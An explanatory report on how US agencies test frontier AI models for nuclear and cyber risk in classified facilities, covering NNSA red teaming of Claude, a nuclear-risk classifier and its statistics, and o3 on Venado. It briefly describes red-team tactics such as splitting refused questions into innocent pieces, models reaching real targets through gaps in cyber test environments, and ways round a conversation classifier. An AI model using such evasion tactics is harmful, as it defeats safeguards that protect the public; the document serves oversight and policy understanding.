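# Classified and secure government facilities for testing frontier AI models

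## Why test an AI model in a classified facility?

A classified facility is a place, with its own computers and networks, that a government has approved for holding secrets. Since 2024, US agencies have used such facilities to test some frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, mainly to learn whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack computer systems. Most AI testing doesn't require a classified facility. Researchers put questions to a model over the internet and publish the scores. Governments run classified tests when some part of the test has to stay secret, and sometimes when the model itself needs guarding. Most of the public record concerns the United States.

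### The model and its testers

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see how it is used. Ordinary customers never hold the weights. They send text over the internet to the developer's servers, which run the model and return an answer. Government testers can work the same way, or the developer can install a copy of the weights on the government's computers.

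Red teaming is testing in which experts try to make a system do something harmful. A red team for nuclear risk might consist of weapons scientists acting as someone who wants to build a bomb. They rephrase questions the model has refused, split them into innocent-looking pieces, and check how much the answers would help build one.

Publicly sold models refuse many dangerous requests, and separate filters block others. A red team that meets only refusals does not learn what a thief could get out of stolen weights, or what a user could get by bypassing the filters. Developers therefore often supply a reduced-safeguard model, a version with the refusals and filters weakened or removed. CAISI is the AI testing centre at NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards institute. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute, and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. It had completed more than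 40 evaluations by May 2026, and developers frequently gave it such models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) says the purpose is to better understand the models' unmitigated capabilities.

Developers sometimes release a model with different safeguards for different users. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, the general release, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes only to a small number of trusted partners.

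### How the United States keeps secrets

The US government has two parallel systems for classifying information. A presidential order governs the ordinary system, and the Information Security Oversight Office supervises that system and publishes the order's text. Officials may classify information at one of three levels, depending on the damage to national security they would expect from a leak: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. They must be able to identify or describe that damage.

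Nuclear weapons information falls under the other system, which rests on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Its central category is Restricted Data, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified or moved out of the category. The three levels have the same names in both systems. Ordinary information becomes secret when an official decides that it should, but new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is treated as secret from the start, until the Energy Department's Director of Classification rules on it. The Secretary of Energy or the deputy may also classify information that a private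 person or company produced without a government contract.

Much nuclear knowledge is nonetheless open. The same regulation presumes that basic science, civilian power reactors, the general effects of nuclear weapons and general descriptions of how plants make nuclear material are unclassified. It presumes that detailed designs of nuclear explosives, including retired ones, and the critical steps in producing the material are classified.

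To see classified information, a person needs a clearance, which is the government's decision, after a background check, that it can trust them up to a given level. They also need a job-related reason to see the information, called a "need to know". Rooms and computers need accreditation, a formal decision that they may be used to process information at a given level. The most closely held intelligence requires a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building accredited for that purpose. Accredited systems commonly have an air gap, meaning no network connection to the public internet. An air gap does not itself give permission to process classified information, so a university laboratory can have an air-gapped system without accreditation.

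### Why an ordinary connection will not do

Suppose a physicist from a nuclear weapons laboratory, with all the clearances she needs, uses an ordinary office computer to test whether a commercial AI model could help somebody make a particular bomb component. She types a question, and the model returns a confidently worded paragraph that names a material, a shape and a tolerance. She can tell at once whether the paragraph is right, and her job is to write that down.

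A nuclear weapons expert who tests a model on a company's servers reveals something just by asking a question. A useful question has to address the part of the problem that bomb builders find hard, so it points to that part, and the company's servers now hold a copy of it. Grading the answer reveals more. The Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) defines a comment as any activity that would allow someone without access to locate classified information, or to confirm that it is classified or technically accurate. If the expert enters "correct" in the company's form, she confirms the answer to everyone who can read the form. Entering "incorrect" reveals nearly as much, since a reader with fifty graded answers can throw out the bad ones and keep the rest. She also grades the answer if she asks a follow-up such as "are you sure about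 the tolerance?"

She might try to score only the harmless answers and leave the dangerous ones blank, but according to the bulletin, selective use of "no comment" may itself confirm what is classified. The problem remains even if the model drew its answer from a leaked document on the public web, because a leak does not by itself declassify anything. A cleared person who annotates public material in a way that shows it is accurate, as her score sheet would, must send the annotated copy for review and then for protection at whatever level the review assigns.

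The Energy Department wrote the bulletin with publications and websites in mind, so applying it to a chatbot's answers is an inference. The inference is reasonable because the definition covers "any activity" and the current federal regulation keeps the ban on confirming technical accuracy. Penalties for intentional violations can include criminal ones.

Encryption alone doesn't solve the problem either. It protects the text in transit, but the model has to process the question in readable form, on machines that the company's uncleared staff run. Either the government accredits those machines or the company puts a copy of the model on machines that the government has already accredited, and in both cases the test is effectively a classified one.

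### Other secrets, and the model itself

Without access to the secret questions and answers, a developer can only partly assess a model's weapons risks. In its 2024 safety report on the o1 model, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, concluded from unclassified tests that the version with safeguards could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. It added that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, which limited its ability to assess certain steps of weapons development. A comprehensive evaluation, it said, would require the Energy Department's involvement. Anthropic gave the same reason for bringing in the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, which began testing Claude in April 2024.

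In other cases the threshold a model is tested against is itself secret. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House executive order issued in June, told agencies to build a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyber operations, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not explain the secrecy. A plausible reason is that a published threshold would show foreign intelligence services which kinds of attack the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, takes most seriously. It would also let a developer keep a model just below the threshold. The drawback is that a company cannot easily prepare for a threshold it has not seen, and the order provides for sharing assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

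Test results can be sensitive even when every question was harmless. If testers found that one model, with its safeguards off, could reliably break a common type of industrial controller, publishing the result would help thieves choose which weights to steal and attackers choose which equipment to target. Anthropic disclosed no findings from its nuclear pilot because of the sensitivity of the work, as Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* in November 2024. But developers need some version of the results to fix their models. The NNSA provided this by writing a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.

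A secure facility can also protect a model's weights from theft, which matters most for a copy with reduced safeguards. The June 2026 order accordingly makes the government's access to covered models subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, among others. A model may also need to stay off live networks, because in cyber tests it attacks practice targets and could reach real ones through a gap in the practice environment. By September 2026 Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low", a change it had already discussed in a risk report that August and attributed to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

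The risks of theft and escape justify a secure laboratory, but they don't in themselves require a classified one. A commercial laboratory can have guards, vetted staff and an air gap without holding any state secrets, and every copy that a developer sends to a government site is one more copy to protect. A classified laboratory is necessary when the questions, the threshold or the results are secret.

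### Testing a model and using it

News reports often describe an AI model as being "in a classified environment", which can mean that the government is testing the model or using it for its own work. In the tests described so far, the government examines the model to find out what it could do in the wrong hands. But agencies also put models on classified networks to help with tasks such as reading intelligence reports. In the same month that Axios described the nuclear tests of Claude, Anthropic joined Amazon Web Services and the software company Palantir in an arrangement to make Claude available to US intelligence agencies. In early 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement with the Pentagon to deploy its models in classified environments, and listed three uses it ruled out, including mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons. Such terms govern how a customer uses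 a supplier's model, and would make little sense in a red-team exercise, where the purpose is to make the model do what it shouldn't.

Agencies also test models before using them, to check that they are reliable and secure enough for their users. These tests can be confused with safety tests. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, known as NSM-25, separated the two in October 2024. It put the Commerce Department's testers in charge of unclassified safety tests and left the agency that planned to use a model to judge whether it suited national security work.

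In June 2026, President Trump replaced NSM-25 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (White House, 2026), called NSM-25 a burden on the adoption of AI. The new memorandum is mostly about using AI. It directs agencies to give national security staff the most advanced models without delay, and it calls for highly secure computing facilities and a test range for "national security use cases". Computers built under it might also be used to test for dangerous capabilities, but the memorandum does not assign them that task.

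A third activity is testing in ordinary secure offices, without classified information. Testers work behind locked doors and under nondisclosure agreements, often on an unreleased model with reduced safeguards. They may still keep their questions private so that developers cannot train on them and readers cannot learn from them. Much of CAISI's work has probably been of this sort. The NIST announcement states that the centre's agreements with developers "support testing in classified environments", but it does not give the number of the 40-odd evaluations that took place in one.

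### Which risks need a classified test

NSM-25 contained the clearest public division of the work, and the reasoning behind it has outlived the document.

| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | Energy Department, through the NNSA |
| Cyber attack | CAISI | NSA |
| Chemical and biological weapons | CAISI | A plan and a pilot project only |
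| Models acting autonomously | CAISI | No agency named |

The case for classified testing is strongest for nuclear risk. The decisive details of a weapon are Restricted Data by statute, which a presidential memorandum cannot change, and experts can grade answers about them only in a cleared setting. Unclassified tests can still help rule out danger from a weak model, because a model that fails on published nuclear physics is unlikely to manage the secret parts, but they are much less useful for a strong model.

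Testers can learn a lot about a model's cyber risk from published software flaws and practice networks that they build themselves. A classified test becomes worthwhile when it measures the model against something the government keeps secret, such as its own attack tools, software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, or the layout of a military network. The June 2026 order adds the threshold to that list.

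The case is weaker for biology and chemistry. Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data, and published papers cover much of what a tester would want to ask about. Classified information, such as what hostile states or terrorist groups have tried, can still improve the questions. But the White House saw a particular risk in this field that others would misconstrue evaluations and simulations as offensive weapons development, and it told the agencies planning classified tests to prevent this. That risk is lower when outsiders can inspect the test.

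Tests of autonomy have the least need for classification. Whether a model can carry out a long task unsupervised or copy itself to another machine is not a state secret, and a tester can score the attempt without revealing classified information to the developer's staff.

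## What did the nuclear agency and Anthropic do from 2024 on?

The best-documented case of a government testing a commercial AI model in a classified environment began in April 2024, when the NNSA started red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in March. Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to work with the NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories on evaluating a model.

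In October 2024, half a year into the tests, Anthropic recalled its warning from a year earlier that frontier models might pose real risks in cyber operations and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons within two to three years. It now believed the world was "substantially closer to such risks". The passage appears in *AI “Born Secret”?*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

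### Putting Claude in a Top Secret environment

Anthropic told Axios in November 2024 that it believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. It prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, which runs data centres reserved for US government secrets. A copy of Claude probably ran in Amazon's Top Secret cloud, where NNSA staff typed their questions. Neither Axios nor Anthropic said so outright, and Anthropic later wrote only of "a secure environment".

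On that reading, Anthropic would have seen neither the questions nor the answers. It would have learned only what the NNSA chose to share, in a form the agency's classification officers allowed.

The words "top secret" don't establish whether the testers could type Restricted Data, because government approval for Top Secret intelligence does not by itself cover it. The testers may have had both approvals, or they may have kept Restricted Data out of their questions, read the answers on the screen, and written their verdicts on a different system. NNSA (2026) has since announced a commercial cloud approved for Restricted Data at the Secret level, which it set up with Amazon Web Services.

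### The announcement and the first year

The partners kept the work private for seven months, until Anthropic disclosed it in November 2024. By then the testers had moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model that the company had introduced in June, and the pilot was due to run until February 2025. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that there was "a national security imperative" in testing whether AI could generate outputs that posed nuclear or radiological risks.

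The announcement came a few weeks after NSM-25 instructed the Energy Department to run classified tests, but the partnership was older than that instruction and probably served as a model for it. It was separate from the agreements Anthropic and OpenAI signed with CAISI in August 2024, which covered testing models for national security risks before release.

Anthropic disclosed no findings, but it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. The partnership outlasted the change of president in January 2025, although Axios had doubted that such partnerships would. Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that NNSA staff had red-teamed Claude models for a year before the two sides began working on a remedy, and that the evaluations were continuing.

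The national laboratories were meanwhile trying Claude in their own research. At the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam in early 2025, which Anthropic took part in, researchers from several laboratories tested Claude on real problems from their fields, with tasks such as forming hypotheses, planning experiments and analysing results. Anthropic presented the event as building on its work with the NNSA. The scientists wanted to know how much Claude could help them, and a red team tests nearly the same thing for a bomb builder, so a good result at the event is some reason to worry that Claude could also help with weapons.

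### Turning secret knowledge into a filter

In August 2025 Anthropic and the NNSA announced a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations with Claude as harmful or benign, much as a spam filter labels email. It is meant to distinguish a student's question about reactors from an attempt to get help with a weapon. Building it was difficult because the people who knew what such an attempt looks like could not tell Anthropic everything they knew, and Anthropic did not want to give its users' conversations to a nuclear weapons agency.

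Anthropic described the solution step by step in a technical post:

1. NNSA staff drew on their red teaming to write the shareable list of nuclear risk indicators, the signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.
2. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from example prompts that the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic prompts, some worrying and some harmless. "Synthetic" means that no user had ever sent them.
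4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether each label matched the label it expected.
5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response and went round the loop again.

A spokesperson told FedScoop (*Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*) that the company had generated the prompts instead of using real conversations, to protect users' privacy. Anthropic called the gap between a security agency and a private company the most challenging part of the project, harder than the technical work.

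Anthropic has published none of the indicators, so this example is invented. Somebody who asks how a power station controls its chain reaction should pass, but somebody who asks how to shape a certain component, then how precisely, and then how to buy the material without attracting notice should not. The NNSA graded the subject and apparent purpose of a conversation, not its accuracy, so an official could mark the second conversation as harmful without revealing whether any answer in it was correct. This avoids the problem of the physicist at her office computer, whose marks of "correct" and "incorrect" would have confirmed technical facts.

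The indicators still reveal some information, because anyone who reads them learns what the weapons experts think is worth watching for, and so which topics are close to the difficult parts. That is presumably why the NNSA had to control the list's classification level, and why Anthropic has kept the list private, although its staff may use it.

A classifier is also a limited safeguard. It monitors conversations on the developer's own servers but doesn't change what Claude knows, so a thief who copied the weights could run the model without it.

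### What the published figures can establish

Anthropic reported that, in the test with synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons, raised no false alarms on the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Its only errors were the 5.2% of weapons prompts that it passed as benign. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) at first described the 5.2% as harmless conversations that the classifier had taken for harmful ones, and Axios later corrected the article.

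FedScoop put the number of synthetic prompts at more than 300. Anthropic did not publish how many of them concerned weapons, but its percentages give that away. Let *h* be the share of weapons prompts. Since the classifier's only mistakes were the 5.2% of weapons prompts that it missed, its errors make up 0.052 × *h* of the whole set. They also make up 3.8% of the set, because 96.2% of the labels were right. So *h* is 0.038 ÷ 0.052, or about 73%. If the published test used a little over 300 prompts, the counts must have been close to these:

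| | Classifier said harmful | Classifier said benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons prompts | about 219 | about 12 | about 231 |
| Harmless prompts | 0 | about 85 | about 85 |

The claim of zero false alarms therefore rests on about 85 prompts, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent. If the classifier flags a share *p* of harmless conversations, the chance that it makes no mistakes on *n* harmless prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 0.05 gives the largest *p* compatible with a clean run at 95% confidence. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, or 3.5% for 85 prompts. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 29 would still have about a 5% chance of matching Anthropic's perfect score.

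A false alarm rate of 3.5% would be a serious problem for a service that handles enormous numbers of conversations because, as Anthropic notes, nuclear conversations are rare. If there were a million harmless conversations about nuclear matters and 100 real attempts to get help with a weapon, the classifier would catch about 95 of the attempts. At a false alarm rate of 3.5%, it would also flag 35,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than three flags in a thousand would be real. At 0.1%, it would flag 1,000 harmless conversations, and roughly one flag in twelve would be real. To show by testing that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed to run about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

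The detection rate is also uncertain, since catching about 219 out of 231 is compatible with a true miss rate of roughly 3% to 9%. That range matters less in practice because someone working on a weapon would probably need many conversations, and even a filter that missed one in ten would be likely to catch at least one of them. The exception is a user who finds a way of asking that the filter reliably fails to recognise, because the filter would then keep missing the same person.

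These calculations assume that the test prompts were independent samples of what users send, but they weren't. Anthropic generated them from the NNSA's examples, so many were probably similar, and 85 similar prompts carry less information than 85 unrelated ones. Anthropic and the NNSA also went through several rounds of testing and correction. If the final figures came from prompts that had guided the earlier corrections, they overstate the classifier's accuracy. Anthropic called the results preliminary and did not say in its post whether it held back fresh prompts for the last round.

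Anthropic also ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards, and found real conversations "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic then applied hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together, and with that added context the system correctly identified these conversations as harmless.

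During routine testing, Anthropic's red team sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and it flagged them. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the testers were not writing their prompts for the classifier. But Anthropic did not report how many prompts they sent or how many, if any, got through. Professional testers sending deliberately worrying prompts are also easier to catch than a patient adversary who avoids looking worrying. The published record supports only the modest conclusion that the classifier catches fairly open attempts and needs a second check to filter out false alarms.

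### What neither side has published

The only figures published from the partnership describe the classifier, not Claude. The NNSA and Anthropic have not published the red team's questions, Claude's scores, or how those scores changed from Claude 3 Sonnet to its successors. They also have not published the level of help at which the agency would have called a model dangerous.

The existence of a classifier doesn't show how Claude scored. The NNSA may have found that Claude gave the red team real help and wanted a filter quickly, or it may equally have found that Claude gave little help and wanted a filter in place before stronger models arrived. Anthropic's stated reason, that models need closer watching as they become more capable, is consistent with both possibilities.

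The missing threshold is partly a political issue. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) compares AI with the nuclear industry, where Cold War risk analyses set levels of risk that society came to accept. Engineers still judge safety-critical and defence systems against those levels. Governments have agreed on no such levels for AI, although choosing them concerns harm to human life and, in the paper's view, calls for democratic deliberation. The NNSA has long experience of nuclear risk and may well have set a sensible limit, but the public has no way to learn what it is or whether it exists.

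### Does a chatbot add much?

However well the partners did this work, its value is in doubt because a chatbot may add little to what a would-be bomb builder can already find. Princeton CITP's post recounts how John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate who called himself a below-average physics student, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. If he could do that, a model trained mostly on public text seems unlikely to change who can produce a design. The hardest part is getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a chatbot can't supply.

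One reply is that Phillips produced a paper design, and building a working device requires solving a long series of practical problems that come up only during the attempt. An adviser who answers questions at any hour and reads the builder's failed calculations could be most useful there. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation makes a more general version of this point in VCDNP (2025), which describes AI models as increasingly able to gather information quickly and on their own, process it, find useful patterns in it and generate new content, and therefore as a valuable tool for a wide range of criminals. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), writing for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, list a greater risk of nuclear proliferation and nuclear terrorism among the dangers of commercial innovation, though they also list opportunities for nuclear security. Neither work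 measures how much a chatbot would help.

The government also classified Phillips's paper and made it illegal to distribute, although he had used only public sources. Officials evidently thought that correctly combining scattered public facts could be dangerous, and language models do this well. A sceptic can answer that officials classify too readily and that one student's term paper proves little about a bomb.

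How strong the doubt is depends on who is using the chatbot. A lone amateur has no prospect of getting material, so better answers would change very little. A state with a large weapons programme has physicists who know more than the chatbot. But a capable model might plausibly save time or prevent mistakes for a group or small state that has some prospect of getting material and too few experts. The NNSA has presumably measured this, since its red team's purpose was to estimate how much help a model gives. The measurement that would best settle the argument is therefore among the results the agency has kept secret.

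### Could other developers copy it?

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose other members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It hoped to give any AI developer a blueprint for similar safeguards "in partnership with NNSA". A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

Other frontier developers could easily do the engineering, since training a classifier on a few hundred examples is routine work for them. It would be harder to get the indicator list, which the NNSA's staff could write only after a year of red teaming, and the agency's time to check labels. A developer with a different model and different customers would also need its own checks against real traffic, given how news from the Middle East affected Anthropic's traffic. Other companies now have a route to classified testing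 that doesn't depend on Anthropic's arrangement, since CAISI's agreements with developers allow for it.

Anthropic later joined the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to combine frontier AI with the supercomputers and experimental data of all 17 national laboratories. When it joined, it listed the classifier among its past projects with the department. That may mean only that the two sides had finished building it, but such a classifier needs upkeep because users ask new models new kinds of questions.

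### The dispute with the Pentagon

The partnership's most serious trouble came in 2026 from a dispute over military use of Claude that was unrelated to nuclear testing. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each for military uses of AI. It then demanded the right to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, argued that existing law already restricted those uses and that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing". The Pentagon offered to acknowledge the restrictions in writing, but Anthropic rejected the wording because it saw legal loopholes. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, relays a Washington Post account that the standoff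 came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government typically reserves for foreign adversaries. An NNSA spokesperson then told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The spokesperson gave no separate answer about red teaming or the classifier.

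The order could have affected the two parts of the nuclear work differently. The classifier runs on Anthropic's traffic, so a ban on government use would not switch it off. Red teaming requires NNSA staff to use Claude, so Trump's instruction, read literally, would stop it. Without new tests, the agency could not learn what later models can do or keep the indicator list up to date. Trump's post, which Salem quotes, was about how the military fights and terms of service. Nobody in the dispute objected to testing Claude for dangers, but the instruction made no exception for it.

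Hegseth's designation extended beyond the agencies. He announced that no contractor, supplier or partner doing business with the US military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would cover Amazon, which sells cloud services to the Pentagon and had helped prepare Claude for government use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, interpreted it more narrowly, as a ban on using Claude in work that involved a military contract. Federally funded laboratories did not know which interpretation would apply. According to R&D World's *Can your lab still use Claude?*, compliance teams were freezing new Claude deployments, separating accounts by contract, and hurrying to evaluate other companies' models.

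In practice the government did not stop using Anthropic's models. By April the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model, according to two sources in Axios' *Scoop*. Anthropic had limited access to about 40 organisations because it considered the model's offensive cyber abilities too dangerous for wider release. At the time, the department was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security.

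Anthropic and US intelligence agencies then used Mythos to look for weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems, in a classified exercise that tested the systems rather than the model. Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems ...", and he attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time, in a report carried by NDTV as *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*. There is a large difference between finding a flaw and breaking in, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right because the results are classified.

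The cooperation was still fragile. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) cited a New York Times report that the NSA had lost access to Mythos amid the dispute. Also in June, ten days after Trump signed the order setting up voluntary vetting of frontier models, his administration directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers, but said the security concern behind the directive did not warrant such a step. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the administration to reverse the directive, arguing in part that Mythos was good at finding software flaws but "not uniquely good".

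The administration lifted those restrictions around the beginning of July, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. That settled the argument over the two models, but the Pentagon's supply-chain label from the earlier dispute remained, and the six-month phase-out that Trump had ordered in February had almost two months left. The nuclear red teaming had begun as a voluntary arrangement between the agency and Anthropic, and neither was obliged to resume it.

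## Where are classified tests run, and who owns the sites and machines?

A classified test needs a building, a computer, people to operate it, a copy of the model's weights, and a record of the results. In the United States these rarely all belong to one owner, and any owner who withdraws can hold up the test. President Trump's order of February 2026, for example, could stop NNSA staff from querying Claude, but it did not change who owned Claude's weights or the data centre where the NNSA had probably been running them.

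### What there is to own

Ownership is simplest for the land and building, which belong to whoever holds the title. But a government official, not the owner, decides whether classified information may enter a room. The official does this by accrediting the room, which can be in a company's offices or on a military base.

The computer may belong to the government or to a cloud company. Its owner decides what else runs on it and can switch it off. The people who operate it often work for a different organization, and they matter as much as the owner because a system administrator can usually copy any file on the machine, including the model's weights.

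Developers normally keep the legal rights to their weights and license a copy, but whoever holds the file can run the model even if the licence doesn't allow it.

If the test questions contain secrets, the answers and scores probably do too, and the agency responsible for those secrets decides who may read them. The agency could refuse to show a developer the score even if the developer owned the building, the machine and the model.

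### Public laboratories with private operators

Much of the government's classified computing on nuclear weapons takes place at three laboratories: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, whose main site is in Albuquerque. The government owns the sites and equipment and hires a company under a long contract to run each laboratory. The company employs the scientists and computer staff and must follow the Energy Department's secrecy rules. The government covers the company's costs and pays it a fee.

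Each operator is a company that its parent organisations set up to run the laboratory. Triad National Security, LLC manages Los Alamos for the NNSA, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Its members are the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and Battelle, a non-profit research organisation. Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC, a partnership that includes the University of California and the engineering firm Bechtel, began operating Livermore in 2007. National Technology & Engineering Solutions of Sandia, a subsidiary of the industrial group Honeywell, began operating Sandia in 2017.

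Responsibility for a site and its machines can be split among more than two parties. Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers* reports that Sandia operates supercomputers on Kirtland Air Force Base that simulate, for example, one nuclear warhead detonating near another. A Honeywell subsidiary runs these machines for the Energy Department.

If a weapons laboratory tests an AI model, the physicist who writes the questions and grades the answers will often be a contractor's employee with a government clearance. Only the Energy Department can declare the score unclassified. When a new company takes over the contract, it usually keeps most of the workforce, and the buildings, computers and secrets stay in place. Because contractors run the laboratories, rules aimed at contractors, such as Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic, can also affect them.

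### Supercomputers on a classified network

The computing hall at Los Alamos covers 44,000 square feet. When the reporter Joshua Keating visited in January 2026 for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, it held six supercomputers and had space cleared for two more. A library of magnetic tapes there holds nuclear data too sensitive for any accessible network. Gary Grider, the director for high-performance computing, told Keating that it contains "the world's nuclear information."

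Whether a computer in a weapons laboratory is classified depends on the network it is on. The laboratories also do open science, and *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that they often run AI training pipelines and cloud tools in less restricted spaces than their weapons systems, which stay on air-gapped networks.

When Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer to the classified network, it cut off a number of research projects that had been using the machine. Vox gives this as one big reason for buying two new supercomputers, and NNSA (2026) presented the plans for them in July. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) will build both with Nvidia processors. Mission will run "exclusively in the classified space" from 2027, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, and will replace an older system called Crossroads. Vision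 will serve more open scientific work. Vox had expected both to debut in the summer of 2026.

HPE and Nvidia sell the hardware, but this gives them no share in the machines. Equipment that an operator buys for a laboratory with federal money normally belongs to the government.

### An OpenAI model on Venado

Venado is the best-documented example of a government-owned classified computer running a frontier model. HPE built it in 2024 with 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper superchips, which combine a conventional processor with a graphics processor suited to AI, and 920 superchips that have only conventional processors. In August 2025 it was the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world.

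On 30 January 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced that the company would work with Microsoft, then its preferred supplier of computing power, to put "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado. The o-series were OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The same day, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said that it would move the machine to a secure, classified network and share it with researchers from Livermore and Sandia. The model eventually installed was o3.

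According to Vox, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025 with an armed escort and locked metal briefcases that contained o3's weights. Vox is the only source for this detail. It disclosed in the article that Vox Media has a partnership agreement with OpenAI, though that is no particular reason to doubt the account.

Once the model has been delivered by hand, OpenAI cannot monitor the questions, correct a fault or switch the model off from its own offices, because the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet. A new version presumably requires another delivery. The company kept some influence, promising in its announcement "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, and advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. It did not explain there whether those researchers could veto a use or only comment on it.

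Scientists at the three weapons laboratories chat with o3 from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. The figure of about 15,000 in OpenAI's announcement counts scientists across all the national laboratories, not just those with access to Venado. Demand was immediately overwhelming, and Grider told Vox he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it".

Accounts differ on when secret work began. Vox reports that scientists first used the model for a wide range of research and that Venado moved to the secure network in August 2025. Los Alamos National Laboratory's 28 August statement dates the move to "earlier this year", and its 15 May article, *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science*, quotes a laboratory official saying that the move had happened quickly. The laboratory's own May article is better evidence for when the move began. August may be when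 the model became available for classified work, which would reconcile the accounts.

The stated purposes involve using the model rather than testing it. Los Alamos said Venado would support national security research, including the study of how plutonium ages and "effective guardrails against biological threats". Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Vox that AI tools might help design a high explosive that doesn't go off when dropped, or make weapon components cheaper to manufacture. In a red-team exercise, the same scientists would be assessing whether o3 could help an outsider do such things.

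Los Alamos had also tested OpenAI's models in separate work. It helped assess o1's reasoning, and OpenAI says the two worked with wet laboratories, where scientists handle real biological material, to assess the risk that advanced models would help someone create a biological weapon. OpenAI expected this work to lead to collaborations on chemical, nuclear and radiological risks, but neither January announcement says that those would take place on Venado.

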